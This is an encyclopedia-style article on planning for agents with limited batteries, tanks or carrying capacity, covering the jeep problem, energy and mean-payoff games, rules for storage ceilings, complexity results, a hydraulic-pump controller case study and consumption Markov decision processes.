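# Planning with limited storage: batteries, tanks and carrying capacity in formal models of autonomous agents

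## How a limited store changes a plan

Planning with limited storage is the problem of choosing actions for an agent that runs on energy or materials it must carry. A warehouse robot has a battery, a spacecraft has fuel tanks, and a planetary rover has a battery and room for a limited number of rock samples. Each of these is a store, which holds a resource for later use. The agent can exhaust its store, cannot fill it beyond a fixed capacity, and can restock only in certain places or situations. Researchers in automated planning, scheduling, formal verification and game theory use mathematical models of such agents to study whether some plan reaches the goal without exhausting the store, and how much computation it takes to find that plan.

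### The jeep problem

The oldest model of this kind is a puzzle in which a vehicle must cross a desert wider than the distance it can drive on one tank of fuel. The driver may leave fuel at depots along the way and collect it on a later trip, and the task is to get as far as possible on a given supply. *Optimal Logistics for Expeditions* (Rote and Zhang, 1996) traces a version back more than a thousand years, to a Latin puzzle about a camel that eats part of the grain it carries. The puzzle appears in a collection traditionally credited to Alcuin of York. N. J. Fine brought the problem into modern mathematics in 1947, with a jeep as the vehicle.

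If fuel is measured in tankfuls and distance in multiples of the jeep's range on one tankful, the fuel burnt always equals the distance driven. MathWorld works through the case of two tankfuls. The jeep drives out 1/3 of its range, unloads 1/3 of a tankful at a depot and returns to the start on the remaining third. It fills up again, reaches the depot with 2/3 of a tankful, tops up to a full tank and drives one more range. It ends 4/3 of its range from the start.

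For n tankfuls the greatest one-way distance is

1 + 1/3 + 1/5 + … + 1/(2n − 1).

Gale (1970), in *The Jeep Once More or Jeeper by the Dozen*, proved this by counting how often the jeep passes each point. Let the k-mark be the point beyond which the jeep burns exactly k tankfuls, so that the 0-mark is the destination and the n-mark is the start. The jeep must carry more than k tankfuls past any point before the k-mark. Its tank holds only one, so it passes that point outward at least k + 1 times and must return between outward passages, which makes at least 2k + 1 crossings. Between the (k+1)-mark and the k-mark, the jeep burns one tankful and so drives a total distance of one. It covers every part of that stretch at least 2k + 1 times, so the stretch can be no longer than 1/(2k + 1). Adding up the stretches for k = 0 to n − 1 gives the sum above as an upper limit.

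The jeep can reach its maximum distance by setting up a series of fuel depots. If it starts with n tankfuls, it places the first depot 1/(2n − 1) of a full-tank range away and makes n outward trips and n − 1 return trips. These 2n − 1 trips together burn one tankful, leaving n − 1 at the new depot, where the jeep repeats the procedure. At the last depot, one tankful remains, which carries the jeep one full range.

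The sum grows without limit, so the jeep can in principle cross a desert of any width, but the growth is very slow. Sequence *A281355* in the On-Line Encyclopedia of Integer Sequences (OEIS) lists how many terms the sum needs to reach each whole number. The jeep needs 8 whole tankfuls to travel twice its range, 57 for three times, 419 for four times and 3,092 for five times. Each additional multiple of the range increases the fuel needed roughly sevenfold.

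Doubling an already large fuel supply at the edge of the desert extends the jeep's reach by only about 0.35 of the distance it can drive on a full tank, because it still has to carry the extra fuel forward one tankful at a time. Doubling the tank helps much more. The jeep can then drive twice its original full-tank distance without depots, using two of the original tankfuls. The same trip takes more than seven and a half tankfuls with the original tank.

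C. G. Phipps, also in 1947, found a quicker way to explain the odd numbers. He imagined n jeeps setting out together, of which all but one must eventually return. A returning jeep passes every point twice, so it counts as burning fuel twice as fast, and the convoy burns 2n − 1 tankfuls per unit of distance. After 1/(2n − 1) of a unit, it has used one tankful and can leave a jeep behind. Gale thought the argument that a convoy is equivalent to a single jeep was incomplete. *An ode to Phipps' jeep convoys* (De Bondt, 2010) proves the equivalence and works through a crossing of one and a half ranges on 2 5/6 tankfuls.

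Changing the rules changes the distances, but they still grow only logarithmically with the fuel supply. Gale found that several jeeps sharing depots use less fuel each than one jeep alone, but however many there are, f tankfuls per jeep allow a round trip of at most 1 + ln f ranges. Rote and Zhang studied a jeep that may open only whole cans of fuel and can carry one can besides its tank. With n cans, where n is at least nine, its greatest distance in ranges is within 0.005 of 11/6 + log₄(n − 1), so going one range farther takes about four times as many cans.

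### Stores and the resources they hold

The same few quantities describe the jeep's tank and a robot's battery. The resource level is the amount currently in the store, and the capacity is the most the store can hold. An action that uses c units lowers the level by c. A refill raises it, and in many models this happens at a reload state, a place or situation in which the level returns to capacity. The agent has run out if an action needs more than the store contains. Some models forbid actions that would overfill the store, while others allow them and discard the surplus.

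The jeep problem is unusual because the vehicle sets up its own refill points. A delivery drone has to use chargers that are already installed, and the hard part is reaching one before its battery runs out.

Resources also differ in how their levels change over a mission. A spacecraft that cannot refuel only uses up propellant. A robot borrows a charging bay, occupying it while it charges and then freeing it for further use. A satellite's battery both fills and empties, since its solar panels charge it in sunlight and its instruments drain it. Schedulers call this last kind of store a reservoir. In *Integrating Resource Management and Timeline-Based Planning*, Umbrico, Cesta and colleagues describe a reservoir by an interval of allowed levels and a starting level, with a fuel tank as the typical example. They treat borrowing as a special case in which an activity takes out a quantity at its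 start and returns the same quantity at its end, so a method that handles reservoirs can also handle charging bays.

The limits on batteries, tanks and carrying capacity are all physical. Elsewhere in artificial intelligence, a "resource-bounded agent" is often one with limited time or memory for computation, though it may have unlimited electricity. A single machine can face both problems, as when a rover with a weak processor has to plan its battery use, but the two call for different mathematics.

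### States, strategies and objectives

Most of the models use the same basic terms. A state describes the agent's situation, such as the map cell it occupies. An action moves the agent from one state to another at some cost. A strategy is a rule for choosing the next action based on the agent's current state and its history, and a memoryless strategy uses only the current state.

The basic jeep problem is deterministic. In *Deterministic and Stochastic Extensions of the Jeep Problem*, Giffen let fuel consumption vary at random, which is closer to what a vehicle meets on real ground. The standard model for planning under chance is the Markov decision process (MDP), in which the agent chooses actions whose outcomes are random with known probabilities. A more pessimistic model is the adversarial game, in which an opponent picks the outcomes and tries to make the agent fail. *Games on Graphs*,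 by Fijalkow, Aiswarya and colleagues (2023), is the standard reference on games in which the players move along a graph forever. When the moves add to or draw from a store that must not run out, researchers call the game an energy game.

An agent's objective is what it is supposed to achieve. A safety objective requires that the store never run out. A reachability objective requires the agent to reach a target at least once, as a delivery robot must. A repeated-visit, or Büchi, objective requires it to visit the target infinitely often, as a patrol robot should visit its checkpoint.

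*Efficient Strategy Synthesis for MDPs with Resource Constraints* (Blahoudek, Novotný and colleagues, 2021) gives a small example in which the right action depends on how much the agent has stored. An agent with capacity 20 stands at a junction. It can use 2 units to go to a reload state, or use 5 on a gamble that gives it an even chance of reaching its target. If the gamble fails, the agent has to return to the junction, and it needs 10 units in all to gamble, lose and still get to the reload state. An agent that always refuels never reaches the target, and one that always gambles can run out, so neither memoryless strategy works. The agent succeeds if it gambles when the level is at least 10 and refuels otherwise. It never exhausts the store, and since it can try again after every refill, it reaches the target with probability 1.

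The answer changes if an opponent instead of chance decides the outcomes. The opponent can make every gamble fail, so no strategy guarantees arrival. A planner who models ocean currents as an opponent in a game, rather than as chance in an MDP, may therefore conclude that a feasible mission is impossible.

### How hard is it to find a strategy?

Complexity theory sorts problems by how fast the work grows with the length of the input, that is, the number of symbols it takes to write the problem down. Five terms recur in work on stores:

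- P contains the problems that an algorithm can solve in a number of steps bounded by a polynomial in the input length, such as its square or cube.
- NP contains the problems whose "yes" answers have evidence that a computer can check in polynomial time. (For coNP, the same holds of the "no" answers.)
- PSPACE contains the problems that an algorithm can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes.
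- EXPTIME contains the problems that an algorithm can solve in exponentially many steps.
- A problem is undecidable if no algorithm answers it correctly on every input.

P lies inside NP, NP inside PSPACE, and PSPACE inside EXPTIME. A problem is complete for a class if it belongs to the class and is at least as hard as every other problem in it. Mathematicians have proved that P and EXPTIME differ. Whether P and NP differ was still unsettled on 28 November 2026, when Basu and Sabin (2026) explained the question with a Sudoku in *Rumors swirl that AI models have already cracked math secrets too dangerous*. A finished grid takes seconds to check but may take very long to find.

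Even with a single store, some questions remain open. Energy games with one store are equivalent to mean-payoff games, in which two players contest the long-run average of the numbers on their moves. Mean-payoff games are in both NP and coNP, but *Algorithms with Smoothed Polynomial-Time Complexity for Deterministic Discounted-sum and Mean-payoff Games* (October 2026) still described whether they can be solved in polynomial time as a major open question. *A Quasipolynomial Algorithm for ℓ∞ Contractions* (October 2026) provided a route to solving them in quasipolynomial time, which grows faster than any polynomial but far more slowly than an exponential.

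### Writing the level into the state

The most direct way to plan with a store is to make the resource level part of the state. The planner replaces each state with one copy for every possible level, so "in cell 17" becomes "in cell 17 with 342 units left". An action that uses c units leads from a copy at level l to a copy of the next cell at level l − c. If that would take the level below zero, the action leads to a failure state with no way out. Hélouët, Markey and Raha (2019), in *Reachability Games with Relaxed Energy Constraints*, define such expanded graphs for games. A memoryless strategy in the expanded graph can take account of the level because the level is part of the state. For example, the rule "gamble at 10 or more" assigns one action to copies of the junction with at least 10 units left and another action to the rest.

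The expanded graph is finite because the store has a capacity and its level is measured in whole units. There is one copy for each level from zero to the capacity, so ordinary algorithms for graphs, MDPs and games work on the expanded graph unchanged. Without a capacity, the level and the number of copies could grow without limit. The jeep's fuel is infinitely divisible, so it fits this scheme only after the modeller chooses a smallest unit. Halving that unit roughly doubles the number of copies.

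Tracking the storage level can make a model very large. In the largest test problem of Blahoudek and colleagues, an underwater vehicle with a capacity of 500 moves on a map of 50 by 50 cells, which gives 2,500 states. The expanded model has a copy of each state for every level from 0 to 500, or 2,500 × 501 = 1,252,500 states in total. A computer can handle that many, but raising the capacity to 5,000 increases the model to about 12.5 million states while adding only one digit to the problem description. An algorithm that takes polynomial time in the number of copies therefore takes exponential time in the length of the input. Computer scientists call such an algorithm pseudo-polynomial, meaning that it is fast as long as the numbers in the input are small.

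Each additional store multiplies the number of states, so a second store of capacity 500 would bring the underwater vehicle's model to more than 627 million states. *Fixed-Dimensional Energy Games are in Pseudo-Polynomial Time* (2015) shows that, for any fixed number of stores, an algorithm can find the smallest sufficient starting levels in pseudo-polynomial time. The same algorithm takes double exponential time when the number of stores is part of the input.

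A planner can sometimes avoid writing out the whole expanded graph. For an agent with no opponent, Hélouët and colleagues generate each copy only when the search reaches it, which keeps the memory polynomial even though the graph is exponentially large. Against an opponent, they solve the whole expanded game in exponential time. When the store must never overfill, they show that the problem without an opponent is PSPACE-complete and the game is EXPTIME-complete, so solving the game must take exponential time in the worst case.

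Carrying out a strategy takes much less computation than finding one. The agent needs only a table of thresholds and a counter for the current level, and a nine-bit counter can track any level from 0 to 500. Finding a strategy can also be fast if the store refills in a simple enough way. For agents that refill to capacity in a single step at fixed reload states, Blahoudek and colleagues found polynomial-time algorithms that do not encode the level in the model's states.

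## What happens when the store is empty or full

A refill that sets the level to capacity never overfills a store, but when energy arrives in fixed amounts, such as from an hour of sunlight or a long descent, some of it may not fit. In formal models, the level must stay at or above zero. The models differ in how they handle the surplus, and this choice affects which plan is best and how much computation it takes to find one.

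### Rules for a full store

Let b be the level, K the capacity and w the change an action makes, which is negative if the action uses the resource and positive if it adds to it. The simplest rule sets a floor at zero and no upper limit, so the agent may take an action if the new level, b + w, is not negative. A strict upper bound also requires that b + w not exceed K. A saturating upper bound drops that requirement and sets the new level to min(b + w, K), so any excess is wasted. *Infinite Runs in Weighted Timed Automata with Energy Constraints*, by Bouyer, Fahrenberg and colleagues, first posed the planning problems for these bounds and called the saturating kind a "weak" upper bound.

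Some equipment can briefly exceed its working limit without harm. A pressure tank, for example, bursts only at a pressure well above that limit. Hélouët and colleagues model such a soft bound by letting the level exceed the working limit but restricting how often, or by how much, it does so.

For example, a vehicle with a capacity of 10 units must make one climb, which uses 6 units, and one descent, which returns 5, in either order. In this example, the soft bound allows the level to rise as high as 14 for a single step. The table shows the level at the end of the trip.

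| Rule | From 8, climb first | From 8, descend first | From 3, climb first | From 3, descend first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Floor only | 7 | 7 | impossible | 2 |
| Saturating bound | 7 | 4 | impossible | 2 |
| Strict bound | 7 | forbidden | impossible | 2 |
| Soft bound | 7 | 7 | impossible | 2 |

If the battery has only a lower limit, the order of climbing and descending determines whether the vehicle can complete the trip, but every completed trip ends one unit below the starting level. With a saturating battery, the order also affects the final level. If the vehicle starts at 8 and descends first, it has room for only 2 of the 5 units from the descent and finishes 3 units lower than if it had climbed first. Under the strict bound, descending first works only from starting levels of 1 to 5, and climbing first only from 6 to 10.

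The right rule depends on the equipment. An electric car with a full battery can still drive downhill using its friction brakes, so the battery is best modeled as saturating. A strict bound would rule out roads the car can use. Strict bounds suit containers that break or spill when overfilled.

### Combining the legs of a journey

For a saturating battery, three numbers describe everything that a stretch of road does to the charge. Let n be the least charge with which the car can complete the stretch, c the net cost (negative if the car gains energy overall) and t the most charge it can have left at the end. A car that starts with charge b then finishes with

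min(b − c, t), provided that b ≥ n.

The climb in the example has n = 6 and c = 6. Its t is 4, because even a battery that starts full ends at 4. The descent has n = 0, c = −5 and t = 10.

Now let a leg with numbers n₁, c₁, t₁ lead into one with n₂, c₂, t₂. After the first leg the car has min(b − c₁, t₁), and it can go on only if this is at least n₂. That requires b to be at least c₁ + n₂. It also requires t₁ to be at least n₂, since otherwise no starting charge is enough. The second leg takes off another c₂ and applies its own limit, which leaves min(b − c₁ − c₂, t₁ − c₂, t₂). The two legs together therefore behave like a single leg with

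- need: max(n₁, c₁ + n₂)
- cost: c₁ + c₂
- top: min(t₁ − c₂, t₂).

Climbing and then descending requires a starting charge of at least 6 and leaves the battery with at most 9. Descending and then climbing requires only 1 to start but leaves at most 4. Both orders have a net energy use of 1, so a route planner that compared only net energy use would treat them as interchangeable.

Because the combined leg has the same form as its parts, the calculation can continue leg by leg, and three numbers are enough even for a route across a continent. *Optimal Route Planning for Electric Vehicles in Large Networks* (Eisner, Funke and Storandt, 2011) uses charge functions of this kind to plan routes on large road maps. A computer can work out the numbers for a long stretch in advance and treat it as one shortcut. However, two alternative routes between the same towns cannot always be described by one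 set of three numbers. If a steep road requires a starting charge of 6 units and uses 2, while a flat road requires 3 and uses 3, a car with 4 units must take the flat road and a car with 8 should take the steep one, so the planner has to keep both.

Dijkstra's algorithm, the standard method for finding shortest routes, assumes that extending a route never lowers its cost, so negative costs are a problem for it. Eisner, Funke and Storandt solved this problem by shifting the costs, using a technique due to Donald Johnson. The shift works because the car's total energy, which is the charge in its battery plus the potential energy due to its height, never rises along a leg. A descent can turn height into charge but cannot create energy, and any energy that a full battery cannot store is lost. The algorithm can therefore process places in order of decreasing total energy. Height is fixed at any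 one place, so the route that arrives there with the most total energy also arrives with the most charge.

### Running forever

A satellite has to survive one orbit after another. In *ω-Regular Energy Problems*, Dziadek, Fahrenberg and Schlehuber-Caissier (2024) give a simple example of a satellite in low orbit. It spends 35 minutes of each orbit in the Earth's shadow and 55 in sunlight. Its systems use 10 units of energy a minute, and its panels produce 50 a minute in sunlight. It therefore loses 350 units in the shadow and has a surplus of 2,200 in sunlight. Suppose the battery starts at 360 units and can store no more than 750, so any further energy is lost. The level falls to 10, rises to 750, and then alternates between 400 and 750 forever. With a capacity below 350, the satellite runs out of energy in its first full pass through the shadow.

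When the agent controls every move, the problem is to decide whether some infinite path keeps the level within bounds. If the store has a minimum level but no maximum, Bouyer and colleagues show that the agent need only find a path to a loop it can repeat without a net loss of energy. An infinite path through a finite graph must keep completing loops. If all quantities are whole numbers and every loop loses energy, each loop loses at least one unit, so the path eventually drains any starting level. A variant of the Bellman–Ford algorithm, which finds the best paths in graphs whose weights may be negative, can find a suitable loop in polynomial time without making a separate copy of each state for every level.

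In an energy game, an opponent controls some of the states. For each state s, either there is a smallest level L(s) from which the agent can last forever, or no level is enough. If a move changes the level by w and leads to s′, the agent needs at least max(0, L(s′) − w) before the move. The agent chooses the move with the smallest requirement in its own states, but needs enough to meet the largest requirement in the opponent's states.

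An algorithm can find these values by setting every L(s) to zero and raising them until they satisfy the conditions everywhere. It can also stop when a value exceeds the sum of all the amounts used by moves in the graph, because Bouyer and colleagues prove that no finite requirement is larger. The method is only pseudo-polynomial, so it can be slow when the amounts are large. Suppose the agent can either circle a loop that uses 1 unit a lap, or use 1,000,000 units once to reach a place where it can stay without using any. The estimate rises by one unit per round, so the algorithm needs a million rounds to find that the agent must start with 1,000,000 units.

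Either the agent or its opponent has a memoryless winning strategy. That strategy is evidence of who wins, and a computer can quickly check it against the other player's possible replies. Deciding whether the agent can win is therefore in both NP and coNP.

Keeping the store from running empty is linked to mean-payoff games, which concern the long-run average energy change per move. If the agent can keep this average from being negative, the opponent cannot force a loop that loses energy, and a large enough initial level covers temporary dips. A negative average eventually drains any store. For a given starting level, Bouyer and colleagues let the opponent send play back to the start after any move. An opponent who can push the level below zero can then repeat that loss forever, which makes the average negative.

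#### Are mean-payoff games in P?

For decades, researchers looked for a polynomial-time algorithm for mean-payoff games. In March 2026, Ohlmann noted in *A symmetric recursive algorithm for mean-payoff games* that even a deterministic subexponential algorithm was unknown. That autumn, OpenAI announced a quasipolynomial one, which the *OpenAI Math Collection* (2026) lists beside similar algorithms for stochastic and parity games.

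Boros, Elbassioni and colleagues (2015), in *A Pseudo-Polynomial Algorithm for Mean Payoff Stochastic Games with Perfect Information*, called it a long-standing open question whether even ordinary mean-payoff games, which have no chance moves, can be solved in polynomial time. The answer came in November with a polynomial-time algorithm that Kalai (2026) included in a round-up of AI-driven results, *The Polynomial Hirsch Conjecture Is False and Other Big News*. The algorithm finds optimal strategies in zero-sum stochastic games with perfect information, where chance makes some of the moves, so it covers mean-payoff games as a special case. The result holds for all the usual ways of scoring stochastic games, because Andersson and Miltersen proved in 2009 that each version reduces to the others in polynomial time.

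Mean-payoff games are therefore in P, and so are energy games with one store and only a floor. The polynomial bound matters most for models with very large numbers, since pseudo-polynomial methods could already handle a battery with a few thousand levels. It does not automatically extend to saturating stores. Bouyer and colleagues reduce mean-payoff games to energy games with a saturating store but give no reduction in the other direction, and they prove only that the saturating game is in both NP and coNP.

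### Why a strict ceiling makes planning harder

When the store has only a floor, or has a saturating bound, extra charge never hurts. If 40 units are enough in some state, so are 41, and an algorithm needs to track only the minimum for each state. This does not hold with a strict bound. In the example of the climb and the descent, a vehicle at the top of the descent can set off with 3 units but not with 8. One number is no longer enough to describe the levels that work in a given state, and there may be gaps between those levels.

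A strict ceiling and a floor together can also force the agent to hit a level exactly. Suppose an agent with capacity 10 starts empty and passes three stations that offer 3, 5 and 6 units. At each one it must take the whole offer or nothing. A final action uses 10 units and returns it to the start. The agent needs at least 10 units for that action and cannot hold more, so it must collect exactly 10. This is impossible because the offers can add up only to 3, 5, 6, 8, 9, 11 or 14. If the capacity and the amount the final action uses were both 11, the agent could run forever by taking 5 and 6 each round. With a saturating store of capacity 10, it would take everything and waste 4 units.

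With many stations, this becomes the subset-sum problem, which asks whether some numbers in a list add up to a given target and is NP-complete. Bouyer and colleagues used it to prove that planning for a strictly bounded store is at least as hard as every problem in NP, even without an opponent. They also showed that the problem is in PSPACE, but left its exact complexity open. Fearnley and Jurdziński's *Reachability in Two-Clock Timed Automata Is PSPACE-Complete* (2013) proved that the problem is PSPACE-hard by studying a counter that must stay between two limits.

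The problem is EXPTIME-complete when the agent faces an opponent. Bouyer and colleagues prove the lower bound using countdown games. In these games, a player must bring a counter to exactly zero while an opponent influences which amounts the player can subtract next.

| Rule | Agent alone | Against an opponent |
|---|---|---|
| Floor only | P | P |
| Saturating bound | P | NP and coNP |
| Strict bound | PSPACE-complete | EXPTIME-complete |

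Hélouët and colleagues found that reaching a target remains PSPACE-complete without an opponent and EXPTIME-complete with one when the ceiling is a soft bound, which the agent may violate to a limited extent. The agent must still track the storage level, and must also track how much of its violation allowance it has used.

*Energy Games in Multiweighted Automata*, by Fahrenberg, Juhl and colleagues, replaces a store's ceiling with a second, imaginary store that contains the free space in the first. A battery with capacity 10 and level 8 has 2 units of free space, and every action that adds to one store takes the same amount from the other, so a plan has to keep both from running out. Overfilling the battery now means running out of free space, which turns the ceiling on the first store into a floor on the second. One strictly bounded store is thus a special case of two stores with floors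 only.

A single strictly bounded store can represent any number of such stores if their levels are written side by side as groups of digits in one very large number. A planner with ten strictly bounded stores therefore faces the same class of difficulty as a planner with one, although the numbers grow much longer. By contrast, when stores have only a floor and their number is part of the input, even an agent without an opponent faces a problem that is complete for EXPSPACE, the class of problems solvable with an exponential amount of memory.

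Strict bounds can make the question undecidable when the level changes continuously with time. Bouyer and colleagues prove this for games with a single clock and a capacity of 5. They encode two whole-number counters, x and y, as the resource level 5 − 1/(2ˣ3ʸ), and the agent changes the counters by draining and refilling the store for precisely chosen times. The opponent can challenge the agent at certain points, and the agent survives a challenge only if the level is then exactly 0 or exactly 5. Such games can simulate any computer program, so no algorithm can determine the winner in every game.

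Checking a controller that an engineer has already designed is far easier than planning, because the agent has no choices left and the only question is whether the environment can ever push the level out of bounds. Bouyer and colleagues answer this in polynomial time, even with a strict ceiling, by looking for the paths with the lowest and highest totals and for loops that raise or lower the level overall.

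### A correction for saturating stores

The entry "P" for an agent alone with a saturating store took longer to establish than the dates of the papers suggest. Bouyer and colleagues stated in 2008 that small changes to their algorithm for a floor would handle this case, but Dziadek and colleagues showed that they would not.

Bellman–Ford works in rounds and tracks the highest energy level the agent can have on reaching each state. If any of these levels is still rising after as many rounds as there are states, the graph must contain a loop that gains energy. In a saturating store, however, a level also stops rising when the store is full, so the algorithm can miss such a loop.

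Testing a loop by running it once can be misleading about whether the agent can repeat it indefinitely. In one example with capacity 30, the agent arrives at a loop with a full store and has only 20 units after the first lap. Every later lap also ends at 20. The first lap ends 10 units lower than it started because the agent arrived with more than the loop can sustain, not because the loop loses 10 units every time.

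In an earlier version of their work, Dziadek and colleagues concluded that two laps were always enough for the test. They later found a counterexample and corrected that too. In the counterexample, an agent with a capacity of 5 can choose among several detours on each lap, all of which pass a place where it can fill up. If it starts with 5, the detour that looks best brings it back with 4, which is too little to take that detour again. The search keeps moving to a poorer detour until it finds one that the agent can repeat. The number of laps needed can grow in proportion to the capacity, so an algorithm that goes through the laps one by one is only pseudo-polynomial.

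A loop that the agent can repeat forever must either break even or gain energy, and a loop that gains energy eventually fills the store. The repaired algorithm therefore starts a new search from each place where the level can reach capacity, and checks whether the agent can go round the loop and return there with a full store. The number of steps does not depend on the capacity, which restores the polynomial-time result. It also supports the coNP half of the result for games, because fixing the opponent's strategy leaves this one-player problem.

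Dziadek and colleagues solve a more demanding version in which the agent has to do useful work infinitely often. Their satellite must keep sending data to Earth, and each transmission takes 5 minutes and uses an extra 10 units a minute. To keep the model simple, they assume that the satellite transmits in the shadow and that this lengthens the shadow by 5 minutes. An orbit with a transmission then uses 450 units before the sun returns. Under these assumptions, a satellite with a capacity of 400 units could keep running forever only if it never sent data.

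### Finding a large enough capacity

All these problems take the capacity as given. A designer often wants to know how large a battery to buy.

If an agent can survive forever with unlimited capacity, it has a memoryless strategy under which no loop loses energy. With a saturating store, the level can therefore fall from full by no more than the energy used on a path without loops. If the agent starts full, a capacity equal to the total energy used by all the steps in the graph is always enough. The agent may need far less, but the designer never has to consider a larger capacity.

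Strict bounds are harder to satisfy, as an example from Bouyer and colleagues shows. Every hour, an agent goes through three modes in a fixed order and decides how long to spend in each. It uses 3 units an hour in the first mode, gains 6 an hour in the second and uses 6 an hour in the third. It must leave the charging mode when its store is full. With a small store, its best plan is to stay in the first mode until the store is empty, charge until the store is full and spend the rest of the hour in the third mode.

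If the agent starts at level e with capacity K, these stages take e/3 of an hour, K/6 of an hour and the rest of the hour, and the agent ends the hour at 2e + 2K − 6. For K = 2 this is 2e − 2, so any shortfall from a full store doubles every hour. An agent that starts at 2 ends each hour at 2, but one that starts at 1.5 has 1 unit left after an hour and none after two. With a capacity below 2, even an agent that starts full ends each hour with less than it had at the start of that hour. The smallest sufficient capacity is therefore 2, and it works only if the agent starts full. A saturating store of capacity 1 would be enough, because the agent could wait in the charging mode once its store was full.

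Fahrenberg and colleagues consider a robot lawn mower with two stores, a battery of capacity 4 and a grass container of capacity 3. Its charger always supplies 4 units, which ruins the battery unless it is completely empty. Driving to the lawn uses 1 unit of charge, and mowing uses another. Mowing adds 1 unit of grass to the container if the grass is short and 2 if it is tall, and an opponent decides which. The mower can also use 1 unit of charge to remove 1 unit of grass from the container.

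The mower can continue forever if it charges when the battery is empty, mows when it has at least 2 units of charge and at most 1 unit of grass, and otherwise empties the container. With a container of capacity 2, it gets stuck. After it charges to 4 units and mows short grass, it has 2 units of charge and 1 unit of grass. Mowing again could overfill the container, so it must empty the container first, which leaves it with 1 unit of charge, too little to mow and too much to charge.

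Fahrenberg and colleagues note that no battery capacity would let the mower with the smaller container run forever. With a modern charger, the battery saturates, so the mower can recharge from 1 unit and run forever by emptying the container before each mowing.

For agents without an opponent, Fahrenberg and colleagues show how to decide in polynomial time whether any capacities and starting levels allow an infinite run, under either strict or saturating bounds. The problem becomes undecidable if the unknown capacity also appears in the actions, as it does when a charger always delivers "one full battery". A designer can avoid this by fixing the size of the charge before asking how large the store should be.

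### Keeping the level low

For some stores, a high level is undesirable even when it is within the bounds. In *Average-Energy Games* (2015), Bouyer, Markey, Randour and others introduced average-energy games, in which the agent tries to minimise the long-run average of the resource level. This differs from the mean payoff, which is the average change in the level. An agent that alternately gains and uses 1 unit has a mean payoff of zero, and so does one that alternately gains and uses 3. If both start empty, the first has an average level of 0.5 and the second an average of 1.5.

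Without bounds on the level, average-energy games are in NP and coNP, and memoryless strategies are enough. With a floor and a strict ceiling, the problem is EXPTIME-complete. One can solve it by building the expanded graph, labelling each move with the level it leads to, and solving the resulting mean-payoff game to minimise the average level. Removing the ceiling makes ordinary energy games simpler, but not average-energy games. *Bounding Average-Energy Games* (2017) gives a doubly exponential algorithm for a floor alone and proves that the problem is at least as hard as every problem in EXPSPACE.

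An industrial hydraulic system, supplied as a case study by the German company HYDAC, motivated much of this work. *Automatic Synthesis of Robust and Optimal Controllers* (Cassez, Jessen and colleagues, 2009) describes a machine that draws oil under pressure from an accumulator, a vessel that also contains a fixed amount of gas. Adding oil compresses the gas and raises the pressure. The oil level must stay between 4.9 and 25.1 litres, so the accumulator is a strictly bounded store with a capacity of 20.2 litres above its minimum. Within these limits a lower level is better, because the pump uses more energy when it works against a higher pressure, and high pressure also wears out the machine.

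The machine repeats the same pattern of demand every 20 seconds. The pump is either on or off, delivers 2.2 litres a second when on, and must wait at least 2 seconds between switches. The machine's consumption can differ from its nominal rate by 0.1 litres a second, which would add up to 6 litres over a minute of consumption if the error always went the same way. A fixed timetable for the pump would therefore eventually let the oil level go out of bounds, so the controller has to measure the level and adapt.

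Cassez and colleagues treated the design as a game between the pump's controller and the machine's uncertain demand. They looked for a range of oil levels where, from any level in the range, the controller can choose switching times that keep the oil within its limits for a whole cycle and return it to the range at the end, however demand fluctuates. Because each cycle ends within the range, the controller is safe for any number of cycles. Among such controllers, they searched for one that keeps the average oil level low.

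The program UPPAAL-TIGA computed the strategy on a simplified model with discrete oil levels. A second program, PHAVer, then checked the strategy on a model in which the level varies continuously, and the team measured its performance in a Simulink simulation. The average oil level was about 45% lower than with a simple controller that switches the pump at fixed thresholds, and about a third lower than with HYDAC's own improved controller. These results come from simulation, not a running machine, and use oil level as a proxy for energy use and wear.

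Bacci, Bouyer and colleagues returned to the pump in *Optimal and Robust Controller Synthesis Using Energy Timed Automata with Uncertainty* (2018). They wrote the relation between the oil level at the start and end of a cycle as linear inequalities and used algebra to eliminate the unknown switching times. This avoids rounding the oil level to discrete steps and automates the whole design process. Their controllers improved on the earlier results. The same method can also compute the smallest upper limit on the oil level that lets the machine run forever.

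## Finding safe routes between charging stations

The pump in the HYDAC machine tops up its accumulator a little at a time, whereas a robot that docks at a charger can usually stay until its battery is full. The robot then leaves with the same charge whatever it had on arrival. This makes planning much easier, because the planner can ignore how much energy the robot used before it docked.

Brázdil, Chatterjee and colleagues (2012), in *Efficient Controller Synthesis for Consumption Games with Multiple Resource Types*, modelled full refills with a two-player game called a consumption game. Each move uses up some of a resource or refills it completely, and one player tries never to run out. The problem is hard in general, but it can be solved in polynomial time for any fixed number of resource types if the amounts are bounded. Blahoudek, Brázdil and colleagues (2020), in *Qualitative Controller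 Synthesis for Consumption Markov Decision Processes*, replaced the opponent with chance and called the result a consumption MDP.

### The model and an example

A consumption MDP is a finite MDP with reload states and a store of capacity K. Each action has a cost in each state, which is a whole number and never negative. If the agent has level b and takes an action with cost c, its new level is

- b − c if it starts from an ordinary state and b ≥ c
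- K − c if it starts from a reload state and K ≥ c.

If an action needs more than the store holds, the agent has run out, and nothing that happens later can make up for it. The refill takes effect as the agent leaves the reload state, so the agent may arrive there with an empty store. The level is not part of the state, but the agent can observe it and take it into account when choosing an action.

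The algorithms also assume that every loop through the states either uses some of the resource or, in later versions of the model, includes a reload state. An agent therefore cannot keep running forever without refilling. The assumption is mild for robots, which use some power even when idle.

A robot starts at a depot with a charger and goes to look for a lost object. The drive to the search site uses 3 units of charge each way. A search at the site uses 2 units and has an even chance of finding the object. The robot must return to the depot whether or not it succeeds, so a trip with one search uses 3 + 2 + 3 = 8 units. The table shows what the robot can do with different battery capacities.

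| Capacity | Searches per trip | Chance of eventual success | Average trips | Average energy used |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 0 | 0 | – | – |
| 8 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 16 |
| 10 | 2 | 1 | 1.33 | 12 |
| 12 | 3 | 1 | 1.14 | 10.9 |

With a capacity of 7, the robot can drive to the site and back but never has enough charge to search. With 8, it can search once per trip and repeat the trip as often as necessary. The chance that it has found nothing after n trips is 1/2ⁿ, which approaches zero as n grows, so raising the capacity from 7 to 8 raises the chance of eventual success from 0 to 1. A larger battery cannot raise this chance further, but it reduces the driving.

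### Getting back to a charger

The algorithm of Blahoudek and colleagues starts by ignoring the target. For each state s, it computes the smallest amount v(s) that is certain to get the agent to a reload state, however chance turns out. These values satisfy

v(s) = the minimum, over all actions, of (cost of the action + the largest v(t) among its possible outcomes t),

where a reload state counts as 0 when it is an outcome. The algorithm sets every v(s) to infinity and applies the formula repeatedly until nothing changes. For the search robot, the first round gives 3 at the site, the cost of driving home. The second gives 6 at the depot, because the shortest way to a charger from there is to the site and back.

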